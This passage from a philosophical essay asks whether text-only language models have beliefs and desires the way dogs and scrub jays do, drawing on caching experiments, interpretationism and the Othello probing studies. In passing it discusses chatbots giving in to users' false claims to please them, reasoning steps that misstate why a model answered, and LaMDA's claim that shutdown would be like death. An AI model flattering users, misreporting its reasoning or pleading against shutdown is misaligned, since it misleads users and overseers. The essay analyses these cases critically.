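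When the worms had been there for 4 hours, four of these five birds looked first in the worm half. When the worms had been there for 124 hours, every bird looked first in the peanut half. In another group, the experimenters had always swapped old worms for fresh ones before the birds came back, and these jays looked first for worms after both intervals. So the birds in the main group were not simply forgetting worms faster than peanuts. The main group was small, after three other birds failed to bury both foods. But *Revisiting episodic-like memory in scrub jays* (Worsfold, Clayton and Cheke, 2025) reports a previously unpublished study that replicated the earlier findings. Clayton took part in that study too, so it is not fully independent.

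The result fits Stalnaker's definitions well. Suppose a jay prefers fresh worms to peanuts and peanuts to rotten worms, and believes there are worms on the left and peanuts on the right. To get what it wants, it should search on the left if it believes the worms are fresh, and on the right if it believes they are rotten. The tray was empty during the test, so no search could have got the birds any food. Their searches make sense only given what they believed was in the sand, just as the dog's barking makes sense only if it believed the cat was up the oak.

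Someone who doubts that jays have beliefs can try to explain their searching as simpler learning. An animal can associate a place with a food without any belief about when the food arrived. *Episodic memory in animals?* gives the example of a rat that learns to press the left lever for water and the right one for food. The effect of the interval is harder to explain this way, though perhaps the birds learned a fixed rule to avoid worm sites after a long wait. Later work makes this less likely. According to *Why might animals remember?*, jays that find food of one kind decaying at an unexpected rate adjust their searches for other items of that kind.

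Other experiments changed what the birds wanted. In *The Prospective Cognition of Food Caching and Recovery by Western Scrub-Jays*, Clayton, Emery and Dickinson describe jays that buried peanuts in one tray and dog kibbles in another. Before letting the birds search, the experimenters fed them one of these foods as a powder, which made them want it less. The birds then searched more in the tray where they had buried the other food, although they had no new information about the trays.

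Even this might have been a conditioned preference for a tray, so the experimenters designed a test in which conditioning and anticipation led to opposite predictions. Each jay buried three peanuts and three kibbles in each of two trays. It then dug up the peanuts from tray A and the kibbles from tray B, which left only kibbles in A and only peanuts in B. It had now handled peanuts six times at tray A, three times burying them and three times digging them up, but only three times at tray B. If the jay then eats its fill of powdered kibbles, only the association with peanuts should still attract it. Conditioning should lead it to A, where it has handled peanuts more often, while anticipating what it will find should lead it to B, where the peanuts are. The jays preferred B, and within each tray they searched mainly on the side they had not yet emptied.

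Clayton and colleagues are careful not to infer thought from behaviour just because it looks purposeful. Solitary wasps stock their nests in an elaborate sequence that appears to show foresight, yet a small disturbance can disrupt the whole sequence. Jays bury stones when they have no suitable food, so their burying is partly compulsive. The way jays search is better evidence for belief, because it changes with both what they have learned and what they currently want.

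### Whether a chatbot does anything

A text-only chatbot cannot search a tray of sand, but it can write, and writing often affects what people do. If it tells a user that her cat is probably in the maple, she may move her ladder. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that philosophers who define belief by dispositions to act usually count speech as action. Goldstein and Levinstein add that much of human life now takes place in text, and they see no reason to deny beliefs and desires to a person who could act only by writing. That seems right about the person, but she would still have human desires, and it is not obvious that a chatbot has any desires.

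Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist who also writes on philosophy, thinks the answer depends on whether we mean the bare language model or the complete chatbot built around it. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) considers Bob and a fictional chatbot called BOT, which both correctly say that Burundi is south of Rwanda. The bare model inside BOT may know that "Burundi" is likely to follow certain words, but that isn't knowing where Burundi is, just as knowing that "little star" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" isn't knowing anything about stars. The complete chatbot is at least the kind of thing that could have beliefs, but Shanahan denies that a simple one really does, because it can't check whether a sentence is true, as Bob can by looking at the world, consulting a book or arguing with a friend.

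In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) replies to readers who took him to be saying that language models are nothing but word predictors and could never believe anything. He says he was making a point about how to use words. He argues that the word "belief" has its "natural home" among people and other animals that act, find things out and then behave differently. For example, a person asked whether a pot has water in it can go over, look inside and report back, but a simple chatbot can't. Shanahan places systems on a scale, with a bare model at the bottom because it does nothing by itself. A chatbot comes next because it at least behaves, and models that see images, use tools or control robots come higher. The higher a system is on this scale, the less the claim that it has beliefs needs to be qualified.

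This is a sensible account of how people learn to use the word, and it places the jays near the top of the scale. It helps less with a chatbot that states a fact about Burundi, because people often extend words well beyond their first use. People first spoke of currents in rivers, but an electric current is not a lesser kind of current. Bob may also never have checked anything about Burundi, but unlike BOT, he could if he needed to. Shanahan thinks that such an ability must be in place before we can properly ascribe any belief about the shared world.

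### What a chatbot could want

Keith Frankish, another philosopher, thinks that language models have a great many beliefs by the standard of Daniel Dennett's version of interpretationism. On this view, a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational agent predicts its behaviour well and no simpler approach does as well. In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Balzac was married, and it answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine. It then denied that he was in Rome on his wedding day, placed his bride in Berdychiv too, and sent an imaginary admirer there to see the town where he was married. Frankish argues that nobody could have predicted the gist of these answers without crediting the system with a belief about where Balzac was married. He holds this view even though the chatbot put the wedding in Paris in another trial.

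Frankish has more trouble finding a desire to go with these beliefs. Dennett ascribes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. We expect a thirsty animal to want water, and we expect people to want to inform, warn and persuade because they need one another's help. A language model neither feeds nor reproduces, and Frankish can't see what it would gain by telling anyone where Balzac was married. Yet on Dennett's approach, an action with no desire behind it would make no sense.

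Frankish bases his solution on chess computers. Treating a chess computer as wanting to play chess helps us predict its moves, but adding that it enjoys winning doesn't improve the prediction. Frankish thinks that a chatbot likewise wants only to play what he calls the chat game, a one-player game in which the task is to answer each incoming text in a way that is suitably informative, truthful, relevant and clear. In his view, the chatbot wrote "Berdychiv" because it wanted to play and believed that this was a good move. It was not asserting anything or advising Sally, since those acts require a wish to affect a hearer. People's talk needs a richer explanation because it is connected with everything else they do.

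If Frankish is right, a text-only model technically meets Stalnaker's definitions, with a huge number of beliefs and a single desire. But which beliefs it has depends on what that desire is. If the aim of the game is to write what is true, "Berdychiv" is a good move only if Balzac married there, and the belief behind the move is about Balzac. If the aim is to write what a reader will accept, the same move could come from a belief about readers instead. As with the preferences of human raters, we can tell the two aims apart only when people are wrong. When a user insists on something false, a chatbot that corrects them is better described as aiming at truth, and one that gives in as aiming to please.

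Frankish considers a related possibility, that the chatbot's beliefs are about which sentences make good moves. He suspects that this description would predict the same answers as the one in terms of Balzac. If so, on his approach, there is no real difference between them. That is plausible for a system that only writes, but not for a person, who might act on her belief by buying a train ticket to Berdychiv.

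Frankish's claim that a chatbot has only one desire is also open to question. Chatbots now often refuse dangerous requests and sometimes volunteer warnings. Someone can successfully predict that a chatbot will warn a user about a ladder on soft ground by supposing that it wants her to be safe. Frankish can reply that post-training has only added rules to the game, but those rules would then function as desires usually do, and he would have less reason to insist on one desire to play by them instead of several desires with different objects. He would still be right that none of these desires serves a need of the chatbot's own.

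### Evidence from games

Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world internally, but that the evidence on whether the models have robust dispositions to act is inconclusive. Nearly every theory they consider requires both for belief. A model could have rich inner states and still behave too haphazardly for anyone to say what it wants.

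The most suggestive evidence from text alone comes from games. Goldstein and Levinstein cite 2024 work by Mei and colleagues that included the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. After playing the responder, GPT-3 tended to make more generous offers as proposer, while GPT-4's offers stayed the same. After playing the proposer, GPT-4 tended to settle for a smaller share as responder. Goldstein and Levinstein think this suggests that the models can use game theory to deal with other players.

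The changes show that a model's play depends on what has happened so far, but they are weak evidence of a goal. A player who wanted as much money as possible might well learn from having been on the other side. But the models' training text may also include many descriptions of people who became more considerate after changing places, and the models may have continued the text by following that pattern. It is also odd that the same experience changed only one model's offers if both were pursuing money.

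A test modelled on the jays would be more informative. Suppose the model has ten dollars to divide, in whole dollars, and the prompt says that the responder will reject anything below three. A proposer who wants as much money as possible should offer three and keep seven. If the prompt says that the responder will reject anything below five, the proposer should offer five. If the instructions are instead to prevent a deal, the model should offer at most two dollars in the first case and at most four in the second. A model that gets all four cases right uses the same information about the responder for opposite aims, which is much of what Stalnaker's definition of belief requires.

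Current models could probably do this, at least when the game is so simple. But they would be acting on an aim that somebody had given them. Goldstein and Levinstein think that models' sensitivity to prompts is perhaps the most serious threat to the idea that they have beliefs and desires. One reply they consider is that each conversation produces a separate agent, so the agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another agent is writing. Another is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all of a model's different behavior. These replies imply different beliefs as well as different desires, since a system that wants to please may write things it does not believe. Goldstein and Levinstein do not choose between them and call for tests of how consistent a model's strategies are across different prompts.

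### A person who cannot move

Before we apply this criterion to the text-only model, we can test it on people. Surgical patients sometimes receive a drug that stops all voluntary movement, and occasionally the anaesthetic fails and the patient is awake. A woman in this position might hear the surgeon say that he is about to open her left knee. She would believe that he had the wrong knee and badly want to tell him, but she could not move a finger or blink. We would still say that she has the belief, even though she cannot act on it.

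So belief cannot require action at the time it is held. Ramsey recognized this when he wrote that a belief may lead to action only in particular circumstances. The woman is still disposed to act, because she would shout if the drug wore off, just as a glass packed in straw is still fragile. If writing counts as action, a chatbot would meet the requirement whenever it was writing, but that would be little evidence that it has beliefs, since a believer can fail to meet the same requirement.

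A more reasonable demand is that the believer be able to act. The woman on the operating table meets it, since the drug blocks her movements only temporarily. A man whose motor nerves have permanently failed is a harder case, because no ordinary change in his circumstances will let him move again. Yet he can hear that his daughter is coming tomorrow, believe it and look forward to it. If he is able to act, it must be in the sense that he can decide what to do, for example that he would ask her about her new job if he could speak. His case is a problem for interpretationists who rely on behaviour alone, because he gives them none to interpret. Representationalists can say that his beliefs still combine with his wants to produce decisions, even though the decisions never reach his muscles.

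Lacking limbs cannot be enough to make a text-only model fail this demand, because the paralysed man would then fail it too. The model can do more than he can, since its sentences reach people and developers can connect its output to tools or a robot. The important difference is that the man wants to speak to his daughter, and it is doubtful whether anything in a text-only model plays the role in producing its sentences that this want plays in his decision.

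The last possibility is that belief requires a history of action. The woman and the man have both acted in the past, so neither case tests this idea. Suppose a girl has been completely paralysed since before birth but can see, hear and want things. It would be hard to deny that she could come to believe that her mother is in the room. A child who never moved might not learn to see properly, but that would concern how people acquire beliefs, not what a belief is. Someone who thinks history matters could reply that evolution shaped the girl's brain in ancestors who did move, and that their history meets the requirement.

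During pretraining, a model's predictions never affect the text it reads next. In post-training, it writes its own answers, and its weights change according to how well those answers score. This gives it a history of acting with consequences, though a limited one. A jay that digs up a rotten worm sees that worms rot if left too long, whereas the model need not see the result of its answer, because the score only changes its weights.

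The ability to act on a belief is thus the most defensible of these demands, and whether a text-only model meets it depends on how strictly one takes the part about wanting. A patient so apathetic that she currently wants nothing presumably still believes that she is in hospital. If so, a belief only has to be available to guide action if a want arises. A text-only chatbot can do something very similar with a want that the user supplies. If a user wants her cat to come down from a tree, the chatbot can advise her to take the dog indoors, and if she wants the cat to stay there until the vet arrives, it can advise her to leave the dog where it is. Both answers draw on the same information about cats and dogs. Someone with a stricter criterion can reply that the apathetic patient has wanted things before and may do so again, whereas nobody has shown that a text-only model has ever wanted anything.

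## Animals and language models compared

Some criteria are necessary for belief, and others are sufficient. Failing a necessary criterion, such as contact with the world, rules out belief, but meeting it does not establish belief. Meeting a sufficient criterion, such as competent speech for Cappelen and Dever, establishes belief, but failing it leaves the question open. In the table, "passes" therefore means only that the animal or model meets a necessary criterion. The grounding and action criteria each have a strict and a loose version, because philosophers disagree about how much to require.

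| Criterion | Malcolm's dog | Text-only model |
|---|---|---|
| Strict language criterion: belief requires language in Davidson's sense | Fails: it has no language. | Fails: it has never shared a world with the people it writes to. |
| Brandom's requirement: a believer must answer for what it asserts | Fails: it asserts nothing. | In doubt: it can defend a claim within one conversation, but often not in the next. |
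| Speech-suffices view: competent speech is enough for belief | No verdict: the view does not cover creatures that don't speak. | Has beliefs: it answers questions competently. |
| Grounding criterion, strict: belief requires one's own experience of things | Passes: it saw and smelled the cat. | Fails: it has never perceived anything. |
| Grounding criterion, loose: a link through other people is enough | Passes: it has a link of its own. | Passes: people who have seen cats wrote its training text. |
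| Action criterion, strict: belief must serve the holder's own wants | Passes: it wants the cat and goes after it. | In doubt: nobody has shown that it wants anything. |
| Action criterion, loose: belief must be available to serve a want if one arises | Passes: it already acts on a want. | Passes: it can fit its advice to what a user wants. |

The dog fails only the requirements that concern language, and it meets the grounding and action criteria however strictly we read them. The model meets the loose version of each criterion but fails, or may fail, the strict one.

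### Whether one verdict commits us to another

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) put nonhuman animals, infants, computers and robots on a single list of cases where ascribing beliefs provokes argument. It is tempting to think that a generous answer about one of these cases commits us to a refusal in another. Suppose a woman says that the dog believes the cat is in the oak, because it saw the cat run and went after it. A friend replies that she must then deny beliefs to a text-only model, which has never seen or chased anything. But the woman has relied only on this conditional:

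*If something perceives and acts as the dog does, then it has beliefs.*

Even if anything that perceives and acts as a dog does has beliefs, it does not follow that a model without perception has none. That conclusion depends on a separate claim, that anything with beliefs perceives and acts as a dog does.

Likewise, even if competent speech is enough for belief, it doesn't follow that belief requires speech. Someone who attributes beliefs to a language model because it speaks competently can still attribute them to a dog, unless they also think that only things that speak have beliefs.

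If competent speech were both necessary and sufficient for belief, a language model would have beliefs and a dog would not. The reverse would be true if perception and action were necessary and sufficient instead. These two claims are inconsistent, because together they imply that the dog both has and lacks beliefs. But one can consistently hold that each condition is sufficient, in which case the dog and the model both have beliefs, or that each is necessary, in which case neither does.

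All four combinations of verdicts are therefore open:

- Both have beliefs. Interpretationists such as Frankish can say this, and so can anyone who trusts everyday judgements about minds. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that ordinary practice gives a defeasible reason to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, if we understand these states undemandingly. It recommends more caution about consciousness. The same reasoning extends to dogs.
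- The dog has beliefs and the model does not. This suits Searle, who thought that animals have the necessary causal powers and programs alone do not, and anyone who holds the strict grounding criterion. Shanahan comes close to it for simple chatbots.
- The model has beliefs and the dog does not. This would suit someone who made competent speech both necessary and sufficient. It is hard to find a defender, since the philosophers who rely most on a model's speech also attribute beliefs to animals.
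- Neither has beliefs. This follows from Davidson's full account. Philosophers who want to abandon the notion of belief altogether, as Paul Churchland did, reach the same answer, but they reach it for people too.

The friend's argument has some force as an argument about probability. Suppose the woman knows only that an object has a 50 per cent chance of being able to perceive and act. She gives it a 90 per cent chance of having beliefs if it can, and a 20 per cent chance if it can't. Her overall probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55. If she learns that the object neither perceives nor acts, she should lower this to 0.20. Anyone who counts perception as evidence for belief must count its absence as some evidence against belief. But she could reasonably raise the figure again if she learns that the object answers unfamiliar questions well.

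Someone who credits a dog with beliefs because doing so predicts its behaviour can also predict a chatbot's replies by crediting it with beliefs. To treat the two cases differently, she has to explain why successful prediction is better evidence of belief in the dog.

### The evidence in each case

The dog's behaviour is good evidence of something, but it is hard to know exactly what because the dog cannot speak. Davidson saw no way to settle whether the dog thinks of the oak as the oldest tree in sight, whereas a person could tell us.

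Philosophers usually take Davidson to have denied that animals have beliefs. On a milder reading, he held only that nobody could ever confirm that they do. In "Thought and Talk" he wrote that, without speech, "the evidence will not be adequate to justify the fine distinctions" people usually draw between thoughts. In a 1987 essay he discussed monkeys that give a particular cry when they sense danger. He saw no need to ascribe beliefs to them to explain the cry, but added that he was not arguing that they had none. On this reading, the dog may think that the cat is up the oak, but nobody could establish that it does, so the dog's first entry in the table would be "cannot be confirmed".

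This reading fits Davidson's many qualifications in "Thought and Talk", but not his blunter statement there that a creature cannot have thoughts unless it interprets someone else's speech. The scepticism is hard to confine to animals. Davidson pointed out that human behaviour also allows several explanations. A woman pulling on both ends of a string may want to break it, or she may be setting one hand against the other to see which wins. Asking her helps, but we have to interpret her answer too. If the remaining alternative explanations made it impossible to confirm that dogs think, the same would seem to be true of people.

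A defender can reply that speech does more than reduce the number of alternatives, because only speech shows that a creature is acting for reasons and not merely responding to causes. Young vervet monkeys, for example, sometimes give an alarm call for the wrong kind of animal, and adults seem to correct them. The defender doubts that anyone could show that the adults recognise a mistake rather than just change what the young monkeys do. Davidson compared toilet training a child or a dog to fixing a bathtub so that it won't overflow, since neither teaches the concept of a mistake. But this reply again assumes that a believer must have the concept of error, which was the weakest step in Davidson's original argument. The sceptical version is therefore not much easier to defend than the outright denial.

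If an animal has no words, we seem able to test some distinctions between its possible beliefs but not others. Clayton and Dickinson's experiment distinguished jays that believed the buried worms were fresh from jays that believed they were rotten. It is hard to imagine an experiment that would show whether a jay thinks of the worms as the larvae of wax moths.

We can ask a chatbot to draw as many distinctions as we like, but it learned how to answer from people who have beliefs, so its answers may resemble theirs for that reason alone. Birch and Andrews (2024) call a difficulty of this kind the "gaming problem" in *To Understand AI Sentience, First Understand it in Animals*, though they raised it about sentience, the capacity to feel, rather than belief.

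An earlier version of their essay, carried by York University's news site YFile (2023), explains why a chatbot's words are not evidence of feeling in the way an animal's behaviour is. Scientists look for markers of pain in animals, such as tending a wound, or giving up something valuable to avoid a harmful stimulus once it becomes severe enough. An animal that shows many such markers probably feels pain. Google's chatbot LaMDA wrote in 2022 that being turned off would be like death for it, but its training data were full of descriptions of fear that people had found believable, and it was built to produce what a person might write. Such text can mislead people even if nothing intends to deceive them. The same problem arises for machines with bodies. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient for training doctors that responds to pressure with a pained face. Its expression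 is not evidence of pain, as a person's would be, because the robot was built to imitate that expression.

Octopuses and crabs have not learned from human data how to look as if they are in pain. Birch says in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI* that someone studying a mouse needn't worry that it knows what people find persuasive and has decided to persuade them. This gives the woman a reason to treat the dog and the chatbot differently. Ascribing beliefs to them may predict what both will do, but the chatbot's training is a second explanation of why it behaves as if it has beliefs.

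In the case of belief, the problem clearly affects what a chatbot writes about itself. If it says it has always considered oaks easier to climb than maples, it is probably repeating a common turn of phrase. The same goes for a confident tone or a gracious apology. The problem also affects many accounts that models give of their own reasoning. Some models write out intermediate steps before answering. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) cites 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues suggesting that these steps often misstate why the model gave its answer, even though they can look like a record of what it thinks.

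A system can copy descriptions of fear without having any state that functions as fear does, but correct answers to new questions are harder to dismiss as imitation. Suppose a user describes six trees, a fence and a shed roof, and asks which tree her cat could have reached without touching the ground. Nobody has written about that garden before, so the model can imitate a well-informed person only by finding the right tree. To do that, it has to keep track of how the objects are arranged, and keeping track of such things is a large part of what beliefs do. The model may do this without meeting the other requirements for belief. The gaming problem therefore weakens the evidence from belief-like language much more than the evidence from correct answers.

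Birch and Andrews recommend examining a system's computations, rather than its behaviour, for features it could not have acquired by imitation. They add that current theories of consciousness can't identify those features. Researchers who study belief are in a somewhat better position, since Herrmann and Levinstein have at least proposed standards for recognising a belief-like state inside a model.

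Researchers who study language models have unusually good access to their subject. Chalmers recalls the philosopher David Lewis's 1974 problem of how to work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means by his words, given all the physical facts about him. Davidson's version allowed the interpreter only Karl's behaviour. Nobody has all the physical facts about a person or a dog, but the developers of a language model can record every weight and activation, which gives them nearly complete access to its mechanism. We have little access to what produces a dog's behaviour, but we can trust that behaviour, whereas we have to treat a model's with suspicion.

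### The content of the dog's state and of the model's sentence

A dog's state may be hard to describe because it is not structured like a sentence. Chalmers gives the example of a mouse with a map-like representation of places. A map can be right or wrong without containing any sentences. If the dog's state is like a map that marks the cat at the oak, it is wrong because the cat is somewhere else.

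This somewhat weakens Davidson's question about the oldest tree, because a map can mark a place without recording the age of what grows there. We still don't know exactly what the dog's map marks, though further observation could help a little. If a squirrel came down the trunk and the dog ignored it and kept looking up, we would have some reason to think that it was after the cat. But such tests can only separate possibilities that differ in ways that matter to a dog, and we would soon run out of those.

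A language model can draw the distinction that Davidson could not draw for a dog. Suppose a user says that her cat ran up the oak, which is the oldest tree in the garden. A chatbot may then write that the cat is up the oldest tree. If the user corrects herself and says that the beech is older, a good chatbot will withdraw what it wrote about the oldest tree but continue to say that the cat is in the oak. It treats the two claims as different, with different consequences. This is better evidence of precise content than the chatbot's choice of words, since a parrot could repeat a botanist's description.

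It is less clear how these precise claims connect to any tree. Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or also about the world. He thinks models can represent at least the structure of the nonlinguistic world, and that they arguably inherit the meanings of the language they use.

Chalmers also suggests a way to describe what a system represents without first settling how it is connected to its environment. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. A woman on Earth and her exact double there would have different beliefs, because hers would be about water and her double's about the other liquid. Chalmers says that for many purposes we can ignore this difference and describe both as having a belief about "the clear liquid around here".

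A similar description works well for a dog, which can be wrong about the tree over there. It works less well for a text-only model, which has no surroundings for "here" to refer to. We could substitute "the liquid that the writers of these texts called water", but then the content again depends on other people's contact with the world. If a user describes a particular garden, the model can keep it distinct from others. But if two users describe identical gardens in identical words, nothing inside the model indicates which garden it is writing about, whereas two dogs barking at identical trees are each facing a particular tree.

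### Two things called belief

In 1979 the philosopher Stephen Stich asked whether animals have beliefs, and borrowed his young son's answer: "A little bit they do. And a little bit they don't." One way to make sense of this answer is that "belief" may cover more than one thing, so a dog and a language model could each have a kind of belief.

Dennett drew a distinction of this kind between beliefs and opinions. *Two Contrasts* (Dennett, 1991) describes the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs and desires as a craft that predicts behaviour extremely well, even though nobody has written down its principles. Beliefs are the states that this craft ascribes, and dogs can have them. *If you want my opinion* (2007), a guest post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog, defines an opinion as a reflective personal commitment to the truth of a sentence. We often form opinions because someone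 asks for them. The cat's owner may have been glancing at the maple without giving it any thought. When a neighbour asks where the cat is, she has to stop deliberating, put a vague impression into words and say "the maple", which is a view she then has to defend.

The dog gets by with beliefs in this sense and no opinions. A text-only model may have opinions without beliefs, since it resembles a person who constantly has to give an opinion. Once it has picked "maple" as the next word, the rest of the reply will usually support that choice, even if "oak" was nearly as likely. But an opinion is a commitment and not just a sentence, so a chatbot whose answer changes from one conversation to the next has trouble meeting this condition, as it does with Brandom's requirement.

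Keith Frankish developed Dennett's distinction into a theory of two levels of mind in *Mind and Supermind* (2004). Basic beliefs come in degrees and guide behaviour without conscious thought, and animals can have them too. People form beliefs of the higher kind by adopting a policy of treating a sentence as true and using it as a premise in their reasoning. Keeping to such a policy is an action, so it depends on the person's basic beliefs and desires. If the cat's owner has accepted the sentence "The cat is in the maple", she has to believe that she has accepted it and want to reason consistently with it.

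If Frankish is right, a language model without basic beliefs and desires can't have opinions either, because the higher level depends on the basic one. In his later account of the chat game, he does credit a chatbot with many beliefs and a desire to play. But then the case that the model has beliefs rests on basic beliefs, as it does for the dog, rather than on a separate kind that comes with language.

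Chalmers proposes a broader category, generalised propositional attitudes, which includes the mouse's map and the way a bee represents its surroundings. It also includes the states of a thermostat that registers 60 degrees and aims at 70, even if the thermostat has no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense. Researchers could then ask what a language model represents and what its goals are without deciding whether it has a mind.

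Chalmers' categories are useful in practice because they distinguish between representing a war as something that has happened, as something to bring about, and as something supposed for the sake of argument. A developer needs to know which of these a model is doing. But if thermostats also belong in these categories, we can't conclude from the dog's and the model's membership that either is more like a person than a thermostat is. Chalmers does not claim that we can. He thinks that there are several notions of belief, and that the dispute over which one is really belief is at least partly about words. Which systems have states of each sort can still be a matter of fact.

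In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Schwitzgebel expects usage to play a large part in that decision. He is a dispositionalist who counts conscious experiences among the reactions that matter for belief. Chalmers notes that Schwitzgebel has also introduced a modified notion, "belief*", to avoid questions about consciousness. A model could believe* that Paris is the capital of France whether or not it experiences anything. People are unlikely to keep this distinction in conversation, and may start saying that models believe things. That would change what the word covers without giving models any new abilities.

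### Why human beliefs may not divide in two

In people, the two kinds of belief normally work together. The owner who says that the cat is in the maple also looks up at the maple and puts her ladder there. If she put it against the oak, her neighbours would wonder whether she had meant what she said. This makes it doubtful that a human belief is a dog's belief with an opinion added.

In *Belief, opinion and consciousness*, Clark made a related criticism of Dennett. He described Dennett as holding that human thought differs from animal thought only because words give our mental contents "artificial precision and determinacy". Clark thought it a crucial error to explain the difference by adding, in effect, an extra level at the top.

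In *‘Belief’ and Belief*, Marcus defends the view that reason transforms an animal mind into a different kind of mind. He agrees that "belief" has several connected senses, as "healthy" does when applied to a person, a diet and a complexion. But he denies that dogs and adult humans share one state that humans merely use in cleverer ways. He compares the two uses of "belief" to saying that a rat and a toy rat both have tails. A real rat's tail glued to the toy would still not be a tail in the same sense, because it would not be a working part of a living animal. Similarly, finding the same processing in a dog's brain and a person's would not show that they had the same kind of belief.

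His main reason is that people understand the standards that apply to beliefs, whereas dogs are only subject to them. A false belief is defective in a dog as well as in a person, and both ought to act in line with what they believe. But the owner can also ask herself whether the cat is really in the maple, weigh the evidence and thereby determine what she believes. The dog can't do this, and nobody else can do it for the owner.

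Marcus adds an example about doubt. A man may stay back from a cliff edge because he doubts that the fence will hold, or because he is afraid even though he is sure that it will. Suppose a dog won't enter a neighbour's garden that may contain its lost bone but is guarded by a rottweiler. Marcus says that we can't distinguish the dog's doubt about the bone from its fear of the rottweiler. But it seems that an experiment could distinguish them. We could strengthen the smell of the bone with the rottweiler still there, then remove the rottweiler with the smell back at its original strength, and see which change made the dog bolder. Marcus could reply that even a dog whose confidence rises and falls with the smell is not aware that its evidence is weak. That is probably true, but it shows only that the dog lacks a human kind of doubt.

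Marcus allows that human and animal beliefs may be two ways of being a belief. On that view, a dog is still fully a believer even though it has only one of the two kinds. It can't examine its reasons, but its belief functions as a belief without that ability.

The case for belief is weaker for a text-only model than for an animal. Every person who commits to a sentence also perceives and wants things, or once did, so the human case gives us no example of an opinion that exists by itself. If reason transforms an animal mind, the model had no animal mind to transform. Marcus does not draw this conclusion, and he says his theory leaves open which creatures are rational. Infants and animals give us independent reason to think that beliefs can exist without opinions. Evidence that opinions can exist without the perception and wants that support them in people would have to come from the models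 themselves.

Until recently, nothing could write fluently without having lived among people and things, so the lack of earlier examples of belief without perception or bodily action does not prove that it is impossible. Something else might do in a model what perception and desire do in a person, by keeping its answers consistent when a question is reworded and leading it to draw the right conclusions. Whether text alone can produce such a state depends on what a model learns from it.

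## What a model learns about the world from text alone

A user might describe their garden and ask a text-only model which tree their cat could have reached. The model could get the right answer in at least two ways. It might represent where the trees, fence and shed roof are in relation to each other, or it might rely on a crude cue, such as which tree the user mentioned last. Either method can give the right answer in a particular case, so researchers look inside models to find out which one they used.

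### Information and use

Millière and Buckner report that philosophers who explain representation in causal terms largely agree on two conditions. The information condition requires an inner state to reliably carry information about what it represents. The use condition requires the system to use that information in what it does next. Mud on a dog's paws carries information about where the dog has been, but the dog doesn't use the mud to decide where to go. Its memory of the cat running towards the oak meets both conditions, because the dog relies on that memory to go to the tree.

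Researchers test the information condition with probes. They could give a model thousands of descriptions of gardens, record its activations, and train a probe to predict from the activations whether the oak stands next to the fence. If the probe is also right about new gardens, this suggests that the activations carry the information. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the activations might record only the words of the description, and a powerful enough probe could learn to work out the layout from those words itself.

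To test the use condition, researchers change the activations until the probe's output indicates that the oak is far from the fence, and then check whether the model picks a different tree. If it picks the same one, it probably wasn't using that information.

Even if a state passes both tests, we may not know what it is supposed to track. The state that changes when the oak is next to the fence also changes when the text only says it is. If the user has described her garden wrongly, the state is mistaken about the tree but correct about the text. To determine whether the state is supposed to track the tree or the text, Millière and Buckner appeal to its function, which training might supply by selecting states that track the facts.

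Such a standard also lets researchers examine a model's mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". If a probe finds that the activations mark the subject as plural, and changing them to mark it as singular makes the model write "is", then the model probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject. Millière and Buckner consider this good but not conclusive evidence of misrepresentation.

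### The Othello study

The best-known use of these methods involves the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and all the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly give the position, because a disc may have changed colour several times since it was placed.

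Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves from Othello games. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which are full from the start. The training data didn't include the rules or a description of the board. Before training, nothing in the model indicated that the tokens for B4 and C4 stood for neighbouring squares.

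After the network had trained on 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves, its first choice of move in new games was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained copy. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any of the games that began with it. This copy's error rate on games it had not seen was still only 0.02 per cent.

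They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A probe that always output "empty" would be wrong about 47 per cent of the time. Linear probes, which can only add up weighted activations, were never wrong less than 20 per cent of the time. Slightly more complex probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time in the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong at least 25 per cent of the time. This difference makes it unlikely that the probes were computing the position themselves from a record of the moves.

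Li and colleagues changed the activations so that the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. This altered which moves should be legal. If the new position had ten legal moves, they took the network's ten most likely moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when they left the activations alone. The method also worked for positions that no legal game could reach, so the network cannot have memorised what to do in them. The average for those positions was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the change.

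The linear probes had failed because they were trained to classify discs as black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) instead trained linear probes to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent. They could then change which player the network represented as owning a disc by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, and the network's moves changed to match.

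Anyone who knows whose turn it is can convert "black" into "mine" or "yours", so probes for colour and probes for owner recover the same facts. But the network seems to classify discs by owner. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information the researchers looked for, though the network may organise it differently.

Othello is also a very unusual world. A program generated the 20 million games, so there was never a physical board for the network's states to be about. The moves completely determine the position, so a reader who knows the rules can work it out from the list of moves alone. Goldstein and Levinstein compare the rules to a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. The study is strong evidence that predicting the next token can lead a network to build and use a model of something not explicit in the tokens, but much weaker evidence that text about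 cats can connect a network with cats.

### Many local rules

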